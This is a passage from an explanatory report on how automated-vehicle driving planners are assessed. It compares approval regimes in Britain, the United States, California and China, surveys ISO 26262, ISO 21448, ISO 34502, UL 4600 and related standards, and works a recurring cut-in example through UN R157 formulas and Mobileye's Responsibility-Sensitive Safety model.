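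That inference is the weakest step in the British approach. A driver who deals well with a dozen cut-ins will probably deal well with the next, because human skill tends to carry over. Software may handle thousands of ordinary cut-ins smoothly but fail whenever the other vehicle is a low trailer. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary of responses to an earlier call for evidence, reports a related argument from some respondents, that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations.

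### Borrowing from the driving test

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the VCA on a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. They took the framework that driving examiners use to assess people and applied it to the behaviour of vehicles. The agencies intend to use the competencies first for companies that want to run commercial pilots, and the Department for Transport expects them to help with authorisations later.

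The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to be admitted to the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This is a higher standard than an ordinary licence requires, and it has the advantage that an authority could put several such drivers through the same cut-ins and observe how they respond.

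An examiner can notice problems that a collision count misses, such as a planner that hesitates at every merge or gets close to the car in front before braking. But the examiner can only judge what happens during the drive. Dangerous cut-ins are rare, and an examiner cannot ask other motorists to perform one. A good examination would therefore need a test track or a simulator for the critical scenarios, as well as time on the road.

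Companies that want to run a pilot without a safety driver are already subject to much of the future regime. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires a documented safety case and a safety management system, which assessors review using the draft UN regulation as a guide. The system must meet the UN's general safety standard, and any virtual testing must be suitable for its purpose. An applicant that cannot follow a listed assessment method may propose another if it explains why the two are equivalent. Once the pilot is running, the operator must notify the authorities of certain occurrences within 24 hours. These will include collisions and traffic infractions, so the authorities should learn of a planner that regularly crosses solid lines even if nobody is hurt.

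### The case for a higher standard

The Act would allow a standard above that of careful and competent drivers. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one.

The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Some respondents considered the standard of careful and competent driving too low, according to the Department for Transport's summary. They said it is not a high standard even for people, and that adopting it would suggest the government accepts the current number of deaths and serious injuries. They also argued that machines do not get distracted and may detect objects sooner, and that the public would expect more of them. One suggestion was to make automated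 vehicles ten times safer than human drivers.

Some respondents wanted automated vehicles to beat a reaction time of 1.6 seconds, which they said courts treat as reasonable for human drivers. The cut-in example gives their view some support. If a car cuts in 20 m ahead and the gap closes at 10 m/s, a driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react uses 16 m of the gap before braking. If the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², the cars will collide at a relative speed of about 7 m/s. An automated vehicle that did the same would match a driver whom a court might well excuse, even if its sensors and computers were fast enough to avoid the crash.

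Opponents of a higher standard predicted longer checks, higher costs and slower deployment, which would delay the benefits. Companies in the industry also said that such a standard would be impossible to measure and would depart from the emerging international rules. One respondent worried that very cautious automated cars might provoke human drivers to drive more aggressively.

The Department for Transport sided with the opponents and set "equivalent" as the minimum standard. It objects that a higher standard has no definition, and that the behaviours people named for it largely overlapped with those for careful and competent driving. But the department also concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged, so the first objection applies to its own choice too. The argument that a higher standard would cause delay is better. If automated vehicles already drive more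 safely than the average person, as the department infers from Waymo's American record, keeping them off the road leads to more injuries. How many more depends on how much longer the stricter checks would take, which the paper does not estimate.

Respondents also disagreed about who should check the evidence. Some thought the proposed process relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, and compared it unfavourably with the licensing of human drivers and the regulation of medicines. Others asked the government not to add to the UN requirements, so that manufacturers would not have to prove the same things twice.

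The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a membership body for transport technology, supported the draft as a strong foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response yet, so the ten principles and the standard behind them may still change.

### No federal approval in the United States

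An American manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These cover equipment and occupant protection, and none tests whether a planner accepts gaps in traffic that are too small. A company can therefore truthfully certify a car even if nobody outside the company has examined its planner.

Most of the recent federal proposals would not require anyone to check how an automated vehicle drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, and it wants to remove or amend other requirements, such as the one for mirrors. In October it proposed new equipment rules for vehicles that only an ADS can drive, including cyan lights (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). These changes would make it easier to sell a car without a steering wheel.

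NHTSA's main powers over a planner apply once the vehicle is on the road. A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and bad driving by an ADS can be such a defect, as the recalls by Waymo and Zoox showed. NHTSA can open an investigation, demand information and press for a recall even if it has no rule on the specific behaviour, such as driving past school buses.

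NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports to find such defects. Its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a standing order that applies to 106 named companies and covers crashes on public roads if the ADS was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Lesser crashes with property damage go into a monthly report if, for example, the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable ADS crashes a year, roughly half of them in the five-day category.

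The order covers minor crashes as well as serious ones, but not near misses. If an automated vehicle repeatedly pulls out into gaps that are too small and other drivers always brake in time, the company does not have to report it. The draft UN rules would, in principle, cover more of these events because they also require reports of safety-relevant occurrences other than crashes.

### A planned federal test of driving

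NHTSA is now working on rules for how automated vehicles drive. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rulemaking called "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99). NHTSA intends to name the "behavioral competencies" that an ADS needs and to assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It also plans to identify metrics for predicting and tracking safety outcomes for each competency. The tests should take account of the areas in which the ADS would be the only driver.

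The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the aim is for a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Morrison wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The timetable set October 2026 for an advance notice, in which an agency asks for comments before drafting a rule, so binding tests are probably years away even if everything goes to plan.

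On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also opened a consultation on updating its guidance. Guidance can shape what companies put in their safety documentation, but it cannot make a planner illegal. City officials want national policy to cover more than crashes. NACTO, the association of city transport officials, responded to NHTSA's request for comments on its AV framework with *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), which makes recommendations for safe and accessible deployment in cities. NHTSA shares at least one of their concerns, since Morrison told companies in July to stop their cars from obstructing first responders.

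Britain and the United States have thus both settled on assessing behaviours, but they mean different things by this. A British assessor may judge whether the car responded appropriately to the cut-in. An American test would have to specify the gap, the speeds, the permitted result and probably the grip of the road, so that any competent laboratory would reach the same verdict.

### Whether a safety case fits American law

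The statute behind the federal standards requires each standard to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". Self-certification depends on the second requirement. A manufacturer can certify that a car stops within a given distance because it can measure the distance, and NHTSA can later buy the same model and measure it again. If a standard required a convincing safety case, the manufacturer would be certifying that its own argument is convincing. Two competent engineers might disagree about that, and NHTSA could not settle the matter by testing a car.

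This is a serious objection to making the quality of a safety case a federal standard. Fixed tests also have a serious weakness, because they cover only the situations somebody thought of. If NHTSA had published a cut-in test and a pedestrian test ten years ago, a planner that drives past stopped school buses could have passed both. Manufacturers can also tune a planner to published tests. A safety case must cover the whole ODD, including situations that have no official test, and explain why the company believes its tests were enough.

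The two can work together if the law requires something different of each. A regulator can check objectively whether a manufacturer has a safety case, whether it covers a prescribed list of subjects and whether an independent reviewer has signed it. A federal rule could require all three and add a set of repeatable driving tests as a minimum. NHTSA would not have to approve the safety case before sale, but it could demand it after a crash and compare the company's claims with what the car did. This would make it much easier to find a false assumption about, for example, how quickly the system detects a cut-in.

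The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. This requirement is weaker than British authorisation because manufacturers would not need an official's agreement to sell their vehicles. It would still be a considerable change for companies that can now decide for themselves whether to write a safety case.

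### California's permits

States fill part of the gap left by federal rules. California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The department can suspend or revoke its permits, so a company whose cars meet every federal standard can still lose the right to operate them in California.

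In 2025 the department proposed revised rules under which applicants for the two driverless stages would submit a safety case. The legal difficulty described above does not arise here, because an official grants the permit rather than the manufacturer certifying itself. California can also restrict where the cars drive. In November 2026 it banned robotaxis from freeways, which in effect removed those roads from their ODD.

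NHTSA regards such differences between states as a burden. In its planned rulemaking, which is classed as deregulatory, it criticises the "patchwork" of state laws. This suggests that a national test is partly meant to replace some of what states now demand. If a federal test replaced a state's safety case requirement, manufacturers would gain certainty, but nobody would review their evidence on scenarios outside the test.

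### China's national standard

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approves vehicle models before sale. In 2026 it published a draft mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems, which builds on the UN text but has more detailed provisions. For a planner, the extra detail matters most where it turns a general duty into a prescribed test. If an authority fixes the gap and speed of a cut-in, it can check the result directly and rely less on the manufacturer's argument, but only for that cut-in and similar ones.

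### One planner, three systems

| | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The VCA | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if problems emerge; state agencies in California | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| When | Before authorisation, with a yearly assessment of all authorised vehicles | After sale at federal level; before testing and deployment in California | Before sale |
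| Against what | The UN requirements and the behaviour of careful and competent drivers | Equipment standards and the absence of defects that pose an unreasonable risk | National requirements, with a mandatory ADS standard in draft |

Suppose a planner handles cut-ins well on dry roads but brakes slightly too late on wet ones because its designers overestimated the tyres' grip. In Britain, the VCA could discover the error before authorisation if the safety case states the assumed grip and a reviewer questions it, or if a demonstration happens to include a cut-in on a wet road, but otherwise the car will probably pass.

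Current US federal law would let the manufacturer sell the car without disclosing the assumption to anyone. NHTSA would most likely learn of the problem through crash reports, and it would need several similar crashes, or one very clear one, to distinguish a defect from chance. California might catch the problem earlier, at the permit stage. The planned federal tests, and any test prescribed in China, would reveal it only if they included a wet road and a gap short enough for the late braking to matter.

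## What the technical standards ask for

Regulators may catch a planner that brakes too late on wet roads, but they do not tell developers how to find such an error. Engineers use technical standards for that, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standards are voluntary, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

One hazard, a planner that accepts too small a gap, shows how the standards differ. Suppose an automated car is following a lorry at 20 m/s and wants to move into the next lane, where another car is approaching from behind at 30 m/s. The designers have set the planner's minimum gap at 20 m. This is the earlier cut-in, except that the automated car is now the one cutting in. If it moves over at the minimum gap without speeding up, the driver behind again has 1.17 seconds to react before having to brake at 6 m/s² to avoid a collision.

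### Faults: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers usually encounter it first, because it applies to brakes and steering as well as to automation. The first edition dates from 2011 and the current one from 2018.

The work begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers suppose that a function goes wrong in a particular situation. They rate how severe the injuries could be (S0 to S3), how often the situation arises (E0 to E4) and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (C0 to C3). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development has to be.

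Suppose the designers set a minimum gap of 40 m and a memory fault changes it to 20 m. A motorway collision can kill, cars change lanes on almost every motorway trip, and the driver behind may have no chance to react. All three ratings are therefore the highest possible, and the hazard gets level D. The level depends partly on the engineers' opinion of how quickly other drivers react. If they believe that most drivers behind would brake in time, the controllability rating drops by one and the hazard gets level C.

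The engineers then write a safety goal, such as never changing lanes using a corrupted minimum gap, and derive hardware and software requirements from it. For levels C and D, the standard's software part recommends formal verification of software units, which is a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Such a proof could show that the planner never accepts a gap below the stored minimum, but it would hold even if that minimum were too short, such as 5 m.

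If the designers chose 20 m deliberately, it is not a fault under ISO 26262. That standard "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", according to the introduction to a later standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) similarly argues that ISO 26262 does not suit a machine-learning component that runs as built but performs poorly, because the standard deals with failures of hardware and software.

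A third edition of ISO 26262 is in development. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027, while Omnex (2026), a training company, gives the second quarter of 2028. UL Solutions expects the new edition to include guidance on training data for machine learning.

### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, if the designers asked for the wrong thing, or in performance, if the technology cannot do what they asked. In one of ISO's examples, which is very close to the gap problem, a car with adaptive cruise control fails to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front because the specification of the following distance is incomplete.

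An insufficiency can cause harm only once a triggering condition activates it. The 20 m rule leaves out how fast the other car is approaching. This hardly matters if that car is travelling at 21 m/s, but a car closing at 10 m/s is a triggering condition, and moving over in front of it is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows only if the driver behind fails to brake in time. Separating these steps gives engineers several points at which to intervene. For example, they could express the minimum gap in seconds instead of metres, or make the car signal for longer before it moves over.

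UN and EU rules require an assessment of the whole vehicle, but ISO 21448 has one passage on finding weaknesses in planning algorithms and another on verifying the algorithms. A developer can therefore use the standard to gather evidence for a claim about the planner alone.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour (the 2019 version used "safe" and "unsafe"). For the gap rule, the four areas might contain these scenarios:

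| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a car 20 m behind approaches at 1 m/s | Area 2: a car 20 m behind approaches at 10 m/s |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd situation that the planner would handle well | Area 3: a motorcycle hidden behind the approaching car swerves around it |

The motorcycle scenario stays in Area 3 until someone at the company thinks of it or a test reveals it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a sample safety case for an emergency braking system, explains that such a scenario then becomes a known hazardous one. It is now in Area 2, and engineers change the planner or restrict its use until the scenario no longer causes hazardous behaviour, which moves it to Area 1.

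A redesign can also create hazards. If engineers raise the minimum gap to 60 m, the car may never find room to join a busy motorway and may stop at the end of the slip road. The standard therefore requires the developer to repeat the analysis after each modification, according to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

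Some known hazardous scenarios remain. ISO (2019), the predecessor of the current standard, gives the example of an emergency braking system whose radar can mistake manhole covers and drinks cans for obstacles. The engineers in the example eliminate every known cause of false braking except a moving drinks can, which they accept because a can is very unlikely to roll in front of the car.

The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out. Fixing 1,000 situations that each occur once a century does less for safety than fixing a gap rule that causes trouble every day.

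ISO 21448 also requires developers to consider whether the triggering condition and the circumstances that make it harmful tend to occur together. Suppose a car is approaching fast in one lane change out of ten, and one driver in ten is too distracted to brake in time. If the two are independent, they coincide in one lane change out of a hundred. But distracted drivers may be the ones who approach slower traffic too fast, and if the two always occur together, they coincide in one lane change out of ten.

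According to the 2019 text, a hazard can be unacceptable even if it is very rare across the fleet, for example if one structure always makes a car brake too hard. A planner that always pulls out too early at one junction would be unacceptable for the same reason, even if it changes lanes safely almost everywhere else. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), from the French transport ministry, likewise recommends supplementing frequency-weighted risk figures with specific scenarios that the system must handle, however rare they are.

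### How much testing is enough

Developers cannot test unknown scenarios one by one, so ISO 21448 calls for a statistical argument. Developers first set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of collisions. They then use it to derive a validation target, which is a test result that would show the system meets the criterion.

Betschinske and colleagues explain the standard's example, which concerns false emergency braking. Developers divide the distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The system may not brake falsely more than once per that distance, on average. This limit is strict because most false braking does not end in a collision.

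The same method works for the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers cause one collision every 5 million km by moving into too small a gap. If the planner were as bad, its chance of driving *d* km without such a collision would be e^(−*d*/5,000,000), which falls to 5% at about 15 million km. A developer would therefore have to drive about 15 million km without such a collision to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the planner causes fewer of them than human drivers do. The developer may have to repeat the test after changing the planner.

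Betschinske and colleagues also assessed published methods for reducing the distance. Several looked promising, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

The standard gives developers less help in choosing scenarios. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, observe that it specifies neither a technique for generating scenarios nor a metric for judging whether a set of scenarios is adequate. They reviewed 159 articles on scenario generation and concluded that existing techniques did not produce scenarios that met the standard's requirements. Without a metric for adequacy, one developer might test the gap rule in 100 simulated lane changes and another in 100,000, and each could argue that its coverage was sufficient.

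*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the definition of "hazardous event" is ambiguous and that this makes related terms ambiguous too. This matters for a standard that relies on rates, because two teams may count different things. A revision could fix the problem, but the next edition only reached the working draft stage in July 2026, according to the project page for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

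### Foreseeable and preventable collisions: ISO 34502

ISO 34502, also from 2022, describes how to use scenarios to evaluate an ADS during development. According to the scope published by BSI, it applies to limited-access highways and excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the user interface. It therefore covers a lane change on a motorway, but not pulling out of a side street.

The framework builds on the idea that an ADS should avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, a phrase that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in 2019. A situation is foreseeable if people can be expected to drive that way, based on traffic data. A collision is preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. For cut-ins by another car, developers can take the range of gaps and speeds from traffic data and work out which combinations a reference driver of this kind could handle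 without a collision. The planner must avoid a collision in all of these. A cut-in with a gap of 2 m would probably fall outside the set.

When the automated car makes the lane change, developers have to start the comparison with a human driver before the car decides to move over. Otherwise, the planner's own mistake could make a collision look unpreventable. Once the car is halfway into the next lane, with a fast car 20 m behind, even an excellent driver might be unable to prevent a collision, but a careful driver would not have moved over.

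### The safety case: UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It first appeared in 2020, and the third edition added autonomous trucking in March 2023, according to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (2023). Developers have to write a safety case and maintain it throughout the life of the system. The publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, describes the standard as "technology-neutral and non-prescriptive" in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, so it does not set a minimum gap or require a particular test.

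UL 4600 also requires the company to explain why the test results justify a gap of 20 m. A convincing safety case would state what reaction time the designers assumed for the driver behind, where they got the figure, and whether it also holds for a lorry, which needs longer to slow down. It would also explain how the company would find out if the assumption was wrong. For this, the standard uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case.

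The standard contains long, deliberately incomplete lists of prompts, which are topics for the developer to consider. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add whatever else matters for their vehicle and its ODD.

Conformity with ANSI/UL 4600 involves two reviews. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor then mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's principal contributors. The assessor may be an employee of the same company as the development team, as Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports.

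The independent assessor should notice if nobody has justified the 20 m, but may not notice if the justification is wrong. Colleagues of the people who chose the number are mainly responsible for catching that error. This is awkward, but outsiders would struggle to judge a planner's details without the team's knowledge.

### Automated driving and machine learning: ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two newer documents deal with subjects that the older ISO standards do not cover in enough detail. One is a technical specification (TS) and the other is a publicly available specification (PAS). Both formats need less agreement than a full ISO standard and suit subjects that are still developing. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS.

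ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the safety of an ADS from design to validation. Developers can use it to connect the planner's requirements with those of the other parts. For example, if the sensors can detect cars only up to 60 m behind, a car closing at 20 m/s can arrive three seconds after it is first detected, and a lane change often takes longer than that. Raising the planner's minimum gap won't solve the problem, because the car may still be out of range when the planner starts the lane change.

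The specification seems less rigorous about road testing, at least in draft. Betschinske and colleagues quote a line from the draft saying that cars whose user must be ready to take over need about as much test driving as current driver assistance systems. The only reason given is that this "seems appropriate". They point out that the usual calculation would require an unachievable test distance for higher levels of automation. The amount in the draft is achievable, but that is not evidence that it is enough.

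ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It matters for a planner that learned which gaps to accept from recordings of human driving, because no engineer specified a minimum gap such as 20 m. Engineers instead have to examine the training data to find out how many recordings show a fast car approaching from behind and whether the recorded drivers were careful. Because collisions are rare, the data may contain thousands of tight lane changes that ended safely and hardly any that ended in a collision, so a planner could learn that small gaps are safe.

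### Formal methods and simulated search

None of the six documents requires developers to write a formal specification of safe driving or to use falsification, the automated search for scenarios that break it. They differ in how much encouragement they give:

| Document | Current edition | Formal methods | Simulated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Recommended for software units at ASIL C and D | Silent on searching traffic scenarios |
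| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Allowed | Recommended in a simple form |
| ISO 34502 | First, 2022 | Not mentioned in its scope | Compatible, but not mentioned in its scope |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Allowed, if the safety case justifies them | Allowed, if the safety case justifies it |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Not required | Not required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Not required | Not required |

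ISO 21448 offers the best support for simulated search. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that its methods for evaluating unknown scenarios include varying a scenario's parameters systematically or at random. Falsification also varies the parameters, but it uses the result of each run to choose the values for the next. A developer could easily present falsification as an improved version of a method that the standard already lists.

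Formal methods need a longer argument. The tables of methods for decision algorithms and remaining risk in ISO's 2019 text include simulation and randomised tests but no formal methods, although developers may use equivalent methods. The bibliography of the 2022 edition does include a well-known paper that proposes a formal model of safe driving. (A separate standard, IEEE 2846, specifies which assumptions about other road users such models should consider.)

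### How voluntary standards gain force

Regulators often borrow from standards without making them compulsory. The EU regulation's acceptance criteria and validation targets, for example, follow the same procedure as ISO 21448. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of ISO 21448. A manufacturer may use another approach, but will have to explain it to assessors competent in these standards.

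A carmaker that buys a planner can make the recommendations of ISO 21448 binding on the supplier by writing them into the contract. The 2019 text suggests an early agreement on which company is responsible for each activity. Without one, the supplier may assume that the carmaker checked the 20 m gap, while the carmaker assumes that the supplier did.

After a crash, a court may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Ignoring the standard can count against the company, but following it is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. By the same reasoning, a company could be liable for a dangerous gap rule even if the rule met every standard.

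New EU product liability rules will apply to products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will have to presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, unless the company proves otherwise. Breaching a voluntary standard does not trigger this presumption, though an injured person can still use the breach as evidence.

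Insurers have no long record of claims for a new planner, so they may ask about conformity with the standards before deciding whether to insure a fleet and at what price. UL Standards & Engagement lists insurers among the groups it brings together for its work on autonomous vehicles.

### Good process and safe driving

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's objection to the UN's process rules also applies to standards, because conformity shows that a developer followed a good process but doesn't show that the vehicle drives safely. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a presentation by an engineering consultancy, reports that "tick box" mentalities persist after nearly 20 years of work with ISO 26262, even though the standard specifies what to do but not necessarily how. With ISO 21448, a developer could complete every document, choose a lenient acceptance criterion and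 release the planner with its 20 m gap.

Nobody can measure safe driving directly before release, given the 15 million km needed for a single hazard. If a process requires someone to write down the 20 m and defend it, a colleague is more likely to spot the mistake. Besides a process, ISO 21448 requires developers to set a limit on risk and produce test results that meet it. After release, they have to monitor the vehicles, including checking whether their estimate of the risk was accurate.

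This defence works well for ISO 21448 and UL 4600, but less well for ISO 26262, which takes the intended gap as given. The defence also depends on what the developer discloses. An authority that receives only a certificate of conformity learns almost nothing about the gap. To judge whether 20 m is enough, the authority needs to see the acceptance criterion, the assumed reaction time, and the hazardous scenarios that the developer found and accepted.

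## Defining an unsafe manoeuvre precisely

Whether a gap of 20 m is enough depends on the speeds of both cars, how quickly each driver or planner reacts, and how hard each car can brake. A precise definition of an unsafe manoeuvre combines these into a calculation, so that engineers who use the same numbers reach the same verdict. The best-known attempts are a cut-in rule in UN law, a mathematical model from the company Mobileye, and a logic for writing rules that a computer can check. Each can be used to judge the original cut-in, in which a car travelling at 20 m/s moves in 20 m ahead of an automated car travelling at 30 m/s.

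### The UN rule for cut-ins

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference between the two speeds.

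The formula describes a car that does nothing for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². While the car slows to the other car's speed, the gap shrinks by v_rel² / (2 × 6), and dividing that distance by v_rel gives the first term. In the example, v_rel is 10 m/s, so the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The actual TTC is 2.0 seconds, which is above the threshold, so the system must avoid a collision.

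The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, which is when the TTC is measured. A car 1.9 m wide that starts from the middle of a 3.5 m lane has to move 1.1 m sideways to reach that point. This takes 1.1 seconds at 1 m/s, so the rule applies, but only 0.55 seconds at 2 m/s, so it doesn't. In that case, the system has only the general duty to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

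The regulation also defines an "imminent collision risk", which exists when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision. If the planner in the example starts braking after half a second, 3.3 m/s² is enough. If it waits a full second, it needs 5 m/s², and the cut-in becomes an imminent collision risk.

A separate rule applies when the automated car changes lanes, and it does not allow the 20 m minimum gap discussed under technical standards. In an ordinary lane change, the system may not force a car approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². The calculation assumes that the approaching driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, or 1.4 seconds if the system has not tracked the approaching car for long enough before then. The gap must never fall below the distance the automated car covers in one second. With the automated car at 20 m/s and the other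 at 30 m/s, the shortest lawful gap is 4 + 16.7 + 20 = 40.7 m, or 50.7 m with the longer delay. An amendment has since limited ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025).

People negotiated these numbers, though they look as if they came from physics. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) records that the terms of the cut-in formula were still undecided in February 2020, four months before the UN forum adopted the regulation.

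### Two model drivers

An annex to the regulation describes two reference driver models, both different from the formula, as guidance on which collisions a competent and careful human could prevent.

The first driver begins to notice a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds. Braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. If the other car in the example moves sideways at 1 m/s, the first driver starts to brake about 0.4 seconds after the tyre reaches the 0.3 m point and avoids a collision with about 6 m to spare.

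The second model represents a driver who anticipates danger. It checks whether the other car is heading into its path and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² if a collision threatens. At the speeds in the example, it starts to respond to a merging car about 110 m away. It also avoids the collision, so both models class the collision as preventable, but the second driver may already be slowing down while the first is still waiting for the merging car to clearly move over.

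Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, a car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed, and let each model take over in simulation. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

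The first model reacted in 34 events and braked later than the real driver in 27 of them. The median delay was half a second. The model crashed three times, each time because the other car was moving sideways fast and the model's fixed reaction time did not allow for the urgency. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, including five by more than two seconds. In one case, it braked for a car still two lanes away.

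The sample is small and leaves out drivers who swerved or were distracted. But these drivers were not selected for skill, and two thirds were under 35, so a model of a careful driver ought to have done at least as well. A benchmark that brakes too late classes a planner's collisions as unpreventable even when ordinary people avoid them, while one that brakes too early can class a collision as preventable when no human would have seen it coming. A manufacturer can build its own reference driver, as Waymo has done, but an authority then has to assess the model as well as the car.

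### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated that demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours by test driving would take about 30 billion miles. They proposed instead to express the legal duty of care mathematically, in a model Mobileye calls Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The last rule is almost word for word the general duty in Regulation No. 157.

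The first rule requires a safe following distance, which RSS derives from a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it ever will. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react and, unluckily, is accelerating all the while. It then brakes, but only as hard as it has promised to. Three distances matter:

- During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½ a ρ², where v_r is its speed and a its acceleration.
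- While braking to a stop, it covers (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_own).
- The front car, braking to a stop from speed v_f, covers v_f² / (2 b_other).

The safe distance is what the rear car needs minus what the front car needs:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_other)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped.

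For the cut-in, we assume a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the automated car and 8 m/s² for the other. The required distance is then 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 25, or about 110 m, so the actual gap of 20 m is far too small.

Under RSS, the planner is not at fault for the unsafe gap after the cut-in. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. Before the cut-in, the cars were already too close lengthwise, which was harmless because they were in separate lanes. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so the car cutting in has the first duty, which is to stop moving over. The automated car only has to avoid drifting towards it.

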